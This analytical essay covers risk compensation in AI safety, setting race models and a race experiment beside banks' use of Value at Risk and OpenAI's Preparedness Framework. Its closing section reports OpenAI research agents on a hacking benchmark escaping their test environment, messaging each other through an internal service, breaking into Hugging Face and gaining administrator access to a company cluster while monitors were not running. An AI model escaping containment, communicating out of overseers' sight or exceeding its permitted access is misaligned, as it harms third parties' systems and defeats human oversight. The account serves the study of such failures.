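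Another objection is that S in the model represents work that makes a system safer, but many safety researchers spend their time finding out how dangerous systems are. A test that reveals an unexpected ability to help with biological weapons can make a developer more careful. Such work may also bring companies closer to agreement about the risks, which matters because the company that worries least is the most likely to press ahead. Trammell welcomed this point and said that if most safety work has these effects, concern about risk compensation is a reason to keep it that way. But a good result on the same test can reassure people, so the test's effect on caution depends on what the result is and whether it is right.

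Some safety researchers object that the same argument would count against safety work in other fields, where engineers mostly ignored risk compensation and still reduced accidents, as they did with seat belts. These researchers also doubt that companies would slow down noticeably if all AI safety work stopped, which suggests that this work isn't what lets them move fast. Others reply that AI differs from cars because people can build it without understanding it. A new technique may fix only the problems that developers know about, so that their sense of danger falls much further than the danger itself. A single failure might also be irreversible, leaving no chance to learn from it. This reply gives a reason to expect developers to misjudge risk, but much less reason to think that safety work determines their pace, and there is still little evidence on that question.

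### Competing developers

In Trammell's model, a developer can keep the system from existing by not building it. If the developer has rivals, one of them may build a system instead. A summary by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) describes a model by the economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which this possibility can keep firms racing to build human-level AI even when they expect it to do more harm than good. A catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. As the number of firms in the model grows, each firm also puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety.

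In Trammell's terms, rivals lower k. If k falls from 1 to 0 at S = 2, the developer raises C from 1 to 2 and the chance of survival drops from 0.61 to 0.37. More safety work would then leave the risk unchanged, whereas at k = 1 it would have increased the risk. Competition can therefore make AI development much more dangerous without making the offset larger.

Other models make winning depend on performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains one from 2022 by Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and three co-authors. In this model, a safety breakthrough lets each company either build a system of the same performance at lower risk, or accept some of the old risk and aim for higher performance to beat its rivals. The second choice can eliminate the breakthrough's entire safety benefit. The exception is a company that has already pushed performance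 so far that going further would be prohibitively expensive. Safety research therefore helps most when companies are least concerned about safety, as in Trammell's model once capability reaches its limit.

Trager and his co-authors are more sceptical than Trammell that safety improvements could increase total risk. In their model, this can happen only if the improvement works at all levels of performance and the winner of the race depends on performance in a particular way. They think both conditions are unlikely to hold in practice. Trammell's formula includes something like the first condition, since doubling S always lets the developer double C at the same risk. A real safeguard might work well on current models but fail on much more capable ones. Such a safeguard would give a developer less reason to build the more capable models, and Trammell recommends work of this kind. An offset above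 100% is possible, but these assumptions are too strong for it to be the default expectation. Trammell also thinks the offset is usually only partial.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety, so a lower price makes both cheaper. Higher performance improves a developer's chance of winning but can make its system harder to keep safe. In their main example, both safety and performance grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them. Cheaper computing power then makes a disaster more likely if each 1% of extra performance lowers safety by more than 1%. If it lowers safety by 1.5%, doubling the computing power spent on both reduces the odds of a safe outcome by about 16%. If it lowers safety by only 0.5%, the odds improve by about 19%.

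Subsidising computing power for just one developer can also increase the risk. A modest subsidy may intensify the race, while a very large one puts the developer so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. Jensen and his co-authors found that subsidising a developer usually helps if it is much more worried about safety than its rivals, but often increases the risk if it is only slightly more worried.

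### Estimates of the offset in a race

None of these models gives a typical size for the offset, but Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives its size in one hypothetical scenario. Three AI companies compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe that would leave them all with nothing. Each decides what share of its computing power to put into making its models more capable. Gan sets the model up so that they choose 50%, take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top human experts, and face a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not measurements.

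He then makes safety research more productive and lets the companies adjust their pace.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if companies kept their pace | Risk after they speed up | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 75% | – |
| 25% higher | 63% | 66% | 26% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 59% | 34% |
| Doubled | 32% | 44% | 29% |

Better safety research reduces the risk in every case, but the companies' response offsets between a quarter and a third of the reduction. When safety research becomes twice as productive, they put 95% of their computing power into capability research, which is the most the model allows. That limit probably explains why the offset stops growing.

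The companies race because each gets the full benefit of arriving early but counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. A year's head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5. A company will accept another month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, whereas a rule that maximised their joint payoff would allow the delay for a reduction of 0.0025. Under that rule, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%. If only one company slows to the rule's pace, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%.

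Gan uses the model to assess the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. He concludes that the audits could lower the risk by improving safety work, but the companies would still gain as much as before from going faster. His estimate of the offset shouldn't be applied to real companies, because each company's spending on safety is fixed in his model, so none can respond to better safety research by doing less of its own. The offset might also be quite different in a scenario with less danger or a different prize.

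Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic about one kind of safety progress. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance, while safety research raises the level of capability that anyone can reach safely. Above that level, both firms face a continuing risk of disaster. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is high, the firms race only up to the safe level and then keep pace with safety research. In between, either outcome is possible.

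In the simplest version, where the yearly risk of disaster above the safe level is constant, two evenly matched firms are better off racing if that risk is smaller than the extra profit growth from racing. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year at full speed and 5% at the pace of safety research. The firms then prefer to race if the yearly risk is below 5%. A safeguard that cuts the risk from 6% to 4% could therefore lead them to race, and if they never stopped, a disaster would eventually happen. Faster safety research encourages restraint instead, because firms give up less profit growth by waiting. If it raised safe growth to 8%, they would prefer to race only when the risk was below 2%.

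### An experiment with human players

Real people may not make decisions the way they do in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately. If only one player chose it, that player earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6. If both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 units each, compared with 1 each if both chose Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

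The winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk. Players could see their accumulated risk on screen throughout, so unlike developers, they had an exact safety score.

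The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 players. Players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate test, did not predict who would choose Unsafe.

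The rise in Unsafe choices from 55.8% to 64.0% looks like risk compensation, but it offsets only about 3% of the gain in safety. The maximum risk in the 10% group is one-sixth of that in the 60% group, while Unsafe choices are only 15% more common. Even this small offset is uncertain. The researchers added the 10% group later, and about 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for nationality, other characteristics and the pairing of players. The design also limited the offset to about 16%, the result if everyone in the 10% group had chosen Unsafe in every round. A real developer can increase its exposure far more than these players could.

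Players reacted much more strongly to their opponents' choices. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step a player was behind, but this result was only just statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated odds fell slightly with each step behind. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned either analysis in advance, and they warn against treating the results as proof of cause and effect.

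If developers behave like these players, a rival's decision to take a risk would affect them more than a change in the risk itself. This is plausible, since some companies' safety policies explicitly take competitors' conduct into account. But the players risked a few pounds of their own money, and their setbacks harmed nobody else.

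## How banks used Value at Risk before and after 2008

For decades, banks have estimated their risk as a single number, Value at Risk (VaR), and used it to decide how much more risk to take. This practice is new in AI. The players in the race experiment could see their exact risk on screen, but a bank has to estimate its VaR from past prices, and the estimate can be badly wrong. Large American banks disclose their VaR, assets and capital in regular filings, so researchers can check whether a bank takes on more risk when its VaR falls.

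### What VaR measures and leaves out

Suppose a bank holds securities worth $1 billion and wants to know its one-day VaR at 99% confidence, the loss it should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. The simplest method is to calculate what today's portfolio would have gained or lost on each of the past 500 trading days and sort the results. VaR is the sixth-largest loss, because only five days, or 1% of the 500, had larger ones. If that loss is $10 million, the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on two or three days a year.

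VaR depends only on where the cut-off falls, so it would be $10 million whether the five worst days cost between $11 million and $18 million each or between $50 million and $400 million each. Similarly, an attack success rate doesn't measure how much harm each successful attack could do.

A trader can take large risks that VaR does not count. Suppose a customer pays the bank to insure against an event that has a 0.5% chance of happening tomorrow, and the bank owes $100 million if it does. The contract has a VaR of zero at 99% confidence, because the chance of any loss is below 1%. Two such contracts on unrelated events also have a VaR of zero, because the chance that at least one pays out is 0.9975%. With three contracts, that chance is 1.49% and VaR rises to $100 million. A desk with a VaR limit could therefore sell two of these contracts without using any of its limit, even though it could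 lose $200 million.

VaR also leaves out anything that did not happen while the bank was collecting its data. In *The Turner Review* (2009), its report on the financial crisis, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's bank regulator, found that banks often used only about 12 months of prices. A quiet year therefore produced a low VaR even if a crisis was about to start. In The New York Times' *Risk Mismanagement* (2009), one expert compared the data behind two failed Bear Stearns hedge funds to a weather record that contained only rainstorms when a tornado was about to hit.

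Longer records would have helped only partly. Some price moves in the crisis were so large that even models with longer histories put their probability near zero. Many models assumed that gains and losses follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which extreme days are very rare. The FSA saw no clear justification for that assumption. The models also treated each bank as too small to affect prices, but in the crisis many banks held similar securities and tried to sell them at the same time.

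### From trading desks to capital rules

Derivatives dealers pioneered VaR in the 1980s and early 1990s, according to GlobalCapital's *Limitations Of Value At Risk & Introducing Conditional VaR*. J.P. Morgan made it much easier to use in 1994 by publishing its method and data for free as RiskMetrics. VaR measures the risk of currencies, shares and bonds on one scale, so a bank could give every desk a limit and compare them. A trader who reached the limit had to sell, hedge or ask for a higher limit.

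Regulators then let banks use the same number to determine how much capital they needed. Capital is the owners' money in a bank, which absorbs losses before lenders lose anything. In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, allowed banks to use their own VaR models to calculate capital for their trading books, the positions they hold for sale. A bank took its ten-day VaR at 99% confidence and multiplied it by at least three as a margin for error. American commercial banks could use this method from 1998, as *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models* notes. The big American investment banks adopted VaR-based rules in 2004, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog.

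Even with the multiplier, the resulting capital was tiny. The FSA gives figures for four banks in 2007:

| Bank | Trading assets as a share of all assets | Capital required per $1,000 of trading assets | Trading book's share of the bank's total capital requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | $4 | 11% |
| 2 | 28% | $4 | 7% |
| 3 | 57% | $1 | 4% |
| 4 | 27% | $11 | 7% |

Outside the trading book, the older Basel rules required $80 of capital for every $1,000 of corporate loans and $40 for every $1,000 of home mortgages. A bank could hold much less capital against credit by keeping it in the trading book. The FSA found that this was part of the reason banks had greatly expanded their trading books with complex credit products. VaR suited government bonds and major currencies, which a bank can sell within days. The new products were much harder to sell, so banks were increasing their exposure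 where VaR was least reliable. The lower capital requirement gave them a reason to do this even if VaR did not make them feel safer.

### How a lower VaR lets a bank borrow more

A bank's leverage is its total assets divided by its capital. Write A for assets, E for capital and v for VaR per dollar of assets, so that VaR is v × A. If the bank holds capital equal to its VaR, then E = v × A, and leverage is

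A / E = 1 / v

Suppose a bank has capital of 4 and its Value at Risk is 4% of its assets. It can hold assets of 100, borrowing the other 96. If markets calm down and Value at Risk falls to 2% of assets, the same capital supports assets of 200, and the bank can borrow another 100 to buy them. When Value at Risk returns to 4%, the bank has to sell half of what it owns.

| Stage | VaR per 100 of assets | Capital | Permitted assets | Leverage |
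|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 100 | 25 |
| Markets calm down | 2 | 4 | 200 | 50 |
| Markets become volatile again | 4 | 4 | 100 | 25 |
| Same, after the bank has lost 1 | 4 | 3 | 75 | 25 |

Risk per dollar halves and the bank doubles its assets, so its total VaR stays at 4 and the offset is 100%. The bank keeps its estimated chance of failure constant, much as Wilde thought drivers do, except that a written rule sets the bank's target. Basel's multiplier of three reduces the permitted assets at every level of v, but halving v still doubles them.

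If v is too low, the bank ends up in more danger than before. Suppose v fell only because the past year was quiet, and a loss of 4% of assets is as likely as ever. When the bank had assets of 100, that loss would have wiped out its capital of 4. With assets of 200, the loss is 8, twice its capital.

The last row of the table shows why the reversal can be so sharp. A loss of 1 is only 0.5% of the larger portfolio. With v still at 2%, the remaining capital of 3 would support assets of 150, but with v back at 4%, it supports only 75. Samiri (2024) describes this effect on lending, where a bank with a VaR constraint can cut its lending by more than its lost capital would explain when it expects more defaults.

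Rising prices have the opposite effect. If v stays at 4% and the bank's assets rise in value from 100 to 101, its capital rises from 4 to 5. It can now hold assets of 125, so it borrows 24 to buy more. If many banks do this together, they push prices up further and may make markets look calmer still. Adrian and Shin (2007) found in *Liquidity and Leverage* that the leverage of firms that value their assets at current market prices rises strongly in booms and falls in busts.

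Lenders can impose the same rule on a bank that ignores its own VaR. In the repo market, where banks borrow against securities, a lender advances less than the securities are worth, and the difference is called a haircut. A haircut of 4% limits leverage to 25. Lenders typically set haircuts using credit ratings and VaR-based measures of volatility, so calm markets made borrowing easier too. The FSA reports that typical haircuts on asset-backed securities rose from 3–5% in April 2007 to 50–60% in August 2008. A bank that financed itself entirely through such loans could have had leverage of 20 to 33 before the crisis and no more than 2 during it.

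### How closely banks followed the rule

In *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, Adrian and Shin (2014) tested whether banks keep their VaR in proportion to their capital, using data from eight large American banks, including Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers and JPMorgan Chase. VaR per dollar of assets rose sharply in the crisis. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2008, the banks' average leverage fell by more than five times its normal pre-crisis variation, while the ratio of VaR to capital barely changed. The banks cut their assets fast enough to keep total VaR roughly in line with capital.

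Under the rule, leverage rises by about 1% for each 1% fall in VaR per dollar, but over the whole period Adrian and Shin estimated a rise of only 0.38% to 0.48% for the five investment banks in the group. At that rate, halving VaR per dollar goes with leverage that is 30% to 39% higher, compared with 100% higher under the rule. If capital stays fixed and VaR measures risk correctly, the extra leverage offsets 30% to 39% of the fall in risk. During the crisis, from mid-2007 to the end of 2009, leverage and VaR per dollar changed almost one for one.

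These figures don't prove that VaR drove leverage. Assets appear in both ratios, so buying an asset that doesn't change a bank's VaR automatically raises its leverage and lowers its VaR per dollar. VaR per dollar also lagged behind leverage, because banks calculate VaR from past prices. Leverage fell sharply in late 2008, but VaR per dollar didn't peak until June 2009. Quarterly changes in leverage were more closely correlated with the cost of insuring the banks' debt than with VaR per dollar. This suggests that worried lenders forced banks to shrink, which fits Adrian and Shin's theory that lenders limit a bank's borrowing to keep its chance of failure constant.

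The evidence that banks cut back when VaR rose is much better than the evidence that a falling VaR led them to expand during the boom, the period that matters most for risk compensation. From 2001 to early 2007, VaR per dollar stayed in a narrow band, and average leverage rose only slightly before March 2008. The FSA, however, found that leverage rose significantly at many commercial and investment banks from about 2003, while VaR relative to capital did not. The rule would produce that pattern, but it could also arise if banks were expanding for other reasons into assets whose risk VaR understated.

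Borrowing more in calm times can also have benefits. Adrian and Boyarchenko compare an economy in which leverage rises in calm times with one in which it stays constant. In their model, variable leverage makes consumption grow faster and more steadily in normal times, but it also leads to occasional systemic crises. Tighter limits make crises less likely but raise the compensation people require for bearing risk.

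### UBS: a low score for top-rated securities

The Swiss bank UBS wrote off billions of dollars on American mortgage securities in 2007. About $12 billion, two thirds of the total, came from a single desk that never had more than about 40 people, according to *UBS gives a candid account of where it all went wrong*. The desk dealt in collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO pools mortgage securities and divides the pool into slices. The top slice, known as "super senior", loses money only after losses have wiped out every slice below it. The desk kept large amounts of these top slices, which were rated AAA, the highest credit rating.

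Reassured by those ratings, the bank hedged only 2% to 4% of many super-senior positions, because full protection cost more. The ratings also meant that the positions were treated more leniently in the bank's VaR calculation, so the desk could hold large amounts without appearing to take much risk. But the ratings depended on the assumption that mortgages across the country would not go bad together. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission (2008) describes how trouble that started in subprime mortgages spread to the rest of the housing market and then to securities backed by assets such as car loans and student loans.

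UBS was responding to a score that overstated safety, and its risk limits made the error more costly. *UBS report lists failures in risk management* recounts that in 2007 the bank's CDO and mortgage teams were asking for higher risk limits while its own analysts were warning about subprime mortgages. The request suggests that the limits were holding the teams back. If so, a higher VaR for the top slices of CDOs would probably have forced them to hold less.

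This account comes from UBS's own report to shareholders in April 2008. According to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*, UBS's general counsel and internal auditors wrote a longer version for the regulator with help from outside firms, and the accounting firm KPMG judged the shareholder report a reasonable summary of it. A bank that has lost this much may prefer to blame a model rather than its managers, but UBS also admitted that its investment bank had focused on profit at the expense of avoiding risk, and that senior managers had failed to demand risk assessments from the teams involved.

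### Lehman Brothers: a limit that kept rising

Lehman Brothers' main risk limit used a broader measure than VaR, called "risk appetite". *SEC Risk Appetite, Risk Equity Review for CSE* (2005), a Lehman presentation for its American regulator, defines this as the revenue the firm was "prepared to lose" in a year, at 95% confidence. Lehman's staff later told the regulator that risk appetite was the real limit and VaR was more of a warning sign.

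The bankruptcy court's examiner found that Lehman's risk limit did little to constrain it. Lehman raised the limit three times between December 2006 and December 2007, from $2.3 billion to $4.0 billion. In May 2007 the firm committed to buying a $2.3 billion stake in Archstone, a huge property company, but left the stake out of its risk calculation for several months. Including it promptly would have shown that Lehman was over its limit. Lehman's average risk exceeded the limit in every month from July 2007 to February 2008, by $41 million in July and by $708 million in January. The firm's stress tests, which estimate losses in extreme conditions, excluded commercial property and private equity, two of the areas in which it was expanding fastest.

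Lehman raised its risk limit and excluded some items from its risk score, but there is little sign that a good score had encouraged it to take more risk. In 2006 its managers planned to increase revenue by 13% a year, supported by annual increases of 15% each in the balance sheet, capital and risk appetite. The higher limit was therefore part of the growth plan from the start. When the subprime market deteriorated in 2007, the managers saw an opportunity to expand while rivals retreated, because a similar strategy had worked for them before.

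Lehman's staff disagreed about how useful the firm's risk-appetite measure was. Two weeks before the bankruptcy, one risk manager wrote that the measure had failed to give a clear enough warning and that the risk department lacked authority. By then the measure had been above its limit for months at a time, so the lack of authority seems to have been the larger problem. The examiner concluded that the managers' choices were unwise but gave creditors no good grounds to sue, since the limits were the firm's own rules and managers were free to overrule them.

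### JPMorgan: a new model during a breach

In 2012 JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. Its chief investment office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, made the trades. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives the fullest account. In January 2012 the office exceeded both its own VaR limit and the limit for the whole bank. Analysts had concluded that the existing model overstated risk, and at the end of the month the bank hurriedly adopted a new one without the regulatory approval it should have obtained.

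The new model cut the office's reported VaR by about half, which ended the breach without any change in positions. A desk exactly at its limit can roughly double its positions when its measured VaR halves, and the Senate investigators found that the office went on to take substantially more risk. The bank later discovered calculation errors in the new model and returned to the old one in May.

In this case, the bank changed the score, the change relaxed a rule, and more exposure followed. The traders were already over the limit when the new model arrived, so they were probably not just responding to good news about safety. Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013) quotes findings that the office's staff often attacked risk measures as too pessimistic and proposed changes that would lower them. The findings also say that managers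 received regular reports of breaches, but mostly ignored them or raised the limit.

Even so, the model may have made a difference, because without it the office would have needed to sell positions, win a higher limit or stay openly in breach, any of which might have drawn attention. Experts interviewed for *JP Morgan’s ‘London whale’ losses spark VAR debate* disagreed about whether VaR contributed to the losses. The Senate's evidence fits better with the view that it did, though the people who chose the model and its timing deserve most of the blame.

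### The case for VaR

More than a decade before the crisis, Nassim Taleb, an options trader, and Philippe Jorion, a finance professor, disagreed about whether banks should use VaR, though both thought its figures were unreliable. Jorion (1996), in *Risk2*, pointed out that VaR is itself an estimate with a margin of error. A year of data contains only two or three days beyond the 99% cut-off, so one unusual week can change the estimate considerably. Jorion still considered VaR indispensable for controlling risk and wanted banks to use it alongside other methods. Taleb (1997), in *Against Value-at-Risk*, wanted banks to suspend it as "potentially dangerous malpractice".

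The disagreement was partly about risk compensation. Taleb compared VaR to an altimeter that sometimes fails. A pilot who trusts it may fly into the ground, while a pilot with no altimeter looks out of the window. Jorion's position makes sense if a bank without VaR would take the same risks with less understanding of them. Showing that VaR was inaccurate could not settle the disagreement, because the answer depends on what bankers would do without VaR.

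Before the crisis, large American banks' VaR forecasts tended to be too high. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001) found this in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* by comparing the forecasts with the banks' actual trading results. One reason is that trading revenue includes fees, which offset some of the losses on the positions themselves. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, suggested that supervisors also contributed by penalising banks whose losses exceeded VaR too often but not those that set it too high. Such penalties give a bank some reason to make itself look riskier than it is, whereas a company that publishes a safety score usually has an incentive to look safer than it is.

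Later studies found much the same in normal times. In *Value-at-Risk at Commercial Banks Before, During and After Financial Crisis*, Tran, Gilder and Joseph examined seven banks from 2001 to 2014 and found that their internal models tended to overstate VaR. So it was not absurd for JPMorgan's analysts to call their model too conservative.

*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) found that banks' VaR was highly conservative before the 2008 crisis, but that losses during it exceeded VaR far too often and in clusters. Clusters are dangerous because a bank that can survive one very bad day may not survive ten in a month. A cautious record on ordinary days is also weak evidence of how risky rarely traded securities are. Their recorded prices hardly move until someone has to sell, so UBS's mortgage holdings could have looked safe for years in daily comparisons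 of losses with VaR.

VaR can also make banks more careful. The New York Times reported that in December 2006 several of Goldman Sachs's indicators, including VaR, suggested that something was wrong in its mortgage business. The business had lost money ten days in a row, according to NC State's *Poor Risk Management*. About 15 senior traders and risk managers met for three hours to review every position and discuss their sense of the market. Goldman then sold and hedged mortgage securities, months before the market collapsed. The run of daily losses would have been a warning even without VaR, so the case supports paying close attention to several figures more than it supports VaR in particular.

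A clearer example of VaR restraining Goldman came in 2007, when its mortgage traders were betting that prices would fall. In *VaR*, a blog post about an account of these trades, Salmon notes that senior executives forced the traders to unwind bets they wanted to keep, and that rising VaR seems to have been a major reason. In August 2007, when the firm's VaR reached a record $165 million, an executive told the mortgage department that it had to reduce its risk immediately and that this was not open to debate. The department bought back part of its position within days. The traders were right about prices, so reducing VaR cost the firm some profit, but nobody could know that at the time, and the smaller position would have limited the firm's losses if the traders had been wrong.

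RiskMetrics Group (2009), the firm that grew out of J.P. Morgan's project, argued that some of the FSA's reasons for discarding VaR were wrong, and that VaR should still be used wherever a short-term measure of risk is appropriate. The firm had an obvious commercial interest in defending VaR. But part of its argument is consistent with the FSA's own findings, since VaR did much worse on complex credit than on the liquid assets for which dealers had designed it. This difference is a good defence of the measure, but it does not excuse the banks and regulators who applied VaR to everything in the trading book.

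### Did VaR cause the risk-taking or excuse it?

The FSA thought VaR had helped to cause the crisis. It said the mathematics was so complex that directors struggled to judge the risks, and gave them "false assurance" that they could safely ignore rapid growth in lending and assets. The FSA also argued that risk to the whole system may be highest when measured risk is lowest, because banks respond to low figures in ways that make the system more fragile. VaR was low in the spring of 2007, months before markets froze. If the low figures caused the extra danger, the offset was above 100%. But the causal link is inferred from events, because VaR was standard across the industry and the FSA had no comparable group of large banks without it.

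Other findings in the same review suggest that bankers would have felt safe even without VaR. The cost of insuring bank debt was historically low before the crash, and rising share prices seemed to confirm that aggressive growth was working. Investors pressed banks to return capital instead of building it up. Low interest rates had prompted a search for higher returns, credit ratings made complicated securities look safe, and bonuses rewarded profits that later vanished. The FSA called VaR only one factor among many. Goldman and Lehman were both investment banks that measured VaR, yet in 2007 Goldman reduced its mortgage risk while Lehman increased its property risk.

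VaR's effect through the capital rules is easier to establish. The third bank in the FSA's figures had 57% of its assets in the trading book and needed $1 of capital for every $1,000 of those assets. At the rate for corporate loans, it would have needed 80 times as much, and it very probably would not have kept the same trading book on those terms. Some of the assets might have moved elsewhere, since banks were also using separate companies to keep holdings off their balance sheets. But a rule that required so little capital for risky assets surely increased the amount that banks held, whether or not anyone at the bank believed the VaR.

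So VaR probably did more to permit risk-taking than to persuade managers that the risks were safe. UBS is the strongest case of a bank being misled, although its own analysts had also warned it. At JPMorgan, the new model mostly helped people who already wanted more room to take risk. Lehman's measure showed for months that the bank was taking too much risk, and its managers overrode it.

Lehman's risk figures may have reassured its lenders more than its managers. Lehman used its risk-management system to promote itself to investors, rating agencies and regulators, and told some of them that the system was a rigorous check on its traders. It had about $700 billion of assets and $25 billion of capital, so a fall of less than 4% in the value of its assets would have wiped that capital out. It also had to keep renewing hundreds of billions of dollars of short-term borrowing. If the risk figures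 helped keep lenders confident, they let Lehman take on more exposure even while its managers were ignoring the figures.

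## How a capability threshold became a release decision: OpenAI's Astra

Lehman Brothers set its own risk limit and could overrule it. OpenAI has much the same freedom under its *Preparedness Framework*, because it writes the thresholds, runs its own tests and decides what to release. In August 2026, OpenAI warned that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached Critical, the framework's highest level of danger. Less than four weeks later, it had confirmed the rating and released the model.

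### High, Critical and "sufficiently minimize"

The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rated High makes an existing danger significantly worse, while one rated Critical creates a new kind of danger.

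In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit hackers, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is rated Critical if it can find zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't know about) and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also rated Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a goal.

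A Critical model needs sufficient safeguards during development as well as before release, because it could do serious damage from inside the company, for example by hacking OpenAI's own systems. In April 2025 OpenAI had not worked out which safeguards would be enough at that level, so the framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified them.

OpenAI first runs automated tests on a model, and reaching a preset score suggests that it may have crossed a capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which can ask experts to investigate further. The group makes what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment" and doesn't have to follow the scores. If it decides that the model has crossed a threshold, staff list the ways the model could cause severe harm and choose safeguards against each. They also decide how to measure how well each safeguard works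 and set a pass mark for it.

The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, considering the model's abilities, the evidence on the safeguards and the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI attaches no probability to this phrase, so two members could accept every test result and still disagree about whether the remaining risk was small enough. By contrast, a bank using Value at Risk had to state a loss and how often it expected to exceed it.

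The group also has no veto. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, with or without the group's advice, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms.

### What changed between 2023 and 2025

The original framework, from December 2023, relied on scores more directly. OpenAI rated a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, first without safeguards and then with them. It could release the model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. The 2025 version dropped the rating with safeguards. In its list of changes, OpenAI called re-running capability tests on a model with safeguards a "flawed approach". A model that refuses dangerous requests will do badly on a test that consists of them, even if an attacker could easily get around the refusals.

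The 2025 version is looser in some ways but not in all. OpenAI replaced a fixed condition for release with its own judgement of whether the safeguards are good enough. It also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, and gave itself a conditional right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without them. But it now has to test whether each safeguard works as a defence, and the halt at Critical applies until OpenAI has specified a standard, even if the model scores well with its safeguards on.

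Neither version forbids the release of a Critical model. Under the 2023 rules, Astra would have needed a rating of medium or lower with its safeguards on. A model that refuses most harmful requests might well have received that rating, so the older rules would not necessarily have been harder to satisfy.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, a few weeks before the warning about Astra, other OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. That model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best public model at the time.

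Agents running on this model were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. They were supposed to work alone and offline, but they could reach an internal service for installing software that was connected to the internet. The agents used this service to exchange messages and get online. Those stuck on the unsolved tasks then looked for answers elsewhere, and by 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's security monitoring issued an alert on 19 July, the same day agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

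OpenAI already had automated monitors that read the reasoning of many of its models during training and internal use, but it did not run them on these evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. They would probably do less well against a new kind of incident, because OpenAI improved them after studying this one.

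The tests created much of the risk. To find out what its models could do, OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its customers' versions have. It later found that the standard ChatGPT setup can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems during ExploitGym. Removing those safeguards was reasonable only if the test environment could contain the model, but OpenAI had underestimated the model's capabilities. A developer that trusts a score that overstates a model's safety makes the same kind of mistake. But OpenAI hasn't traced its underestimate to any particular score, so the break-in is only indirect evidence about safety scores.

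The company also missed warnings. In late May, one internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the software service. Staff blocked the one route they knew about, rebuilt the service and resumed testing, but the people leading the response didn't know how significant the message board was. The agents were back online by 8 July. Resuming tests after a repair isn't extra risk-taking in itself, but this repair fixed the service without changing the agents' behaviour.

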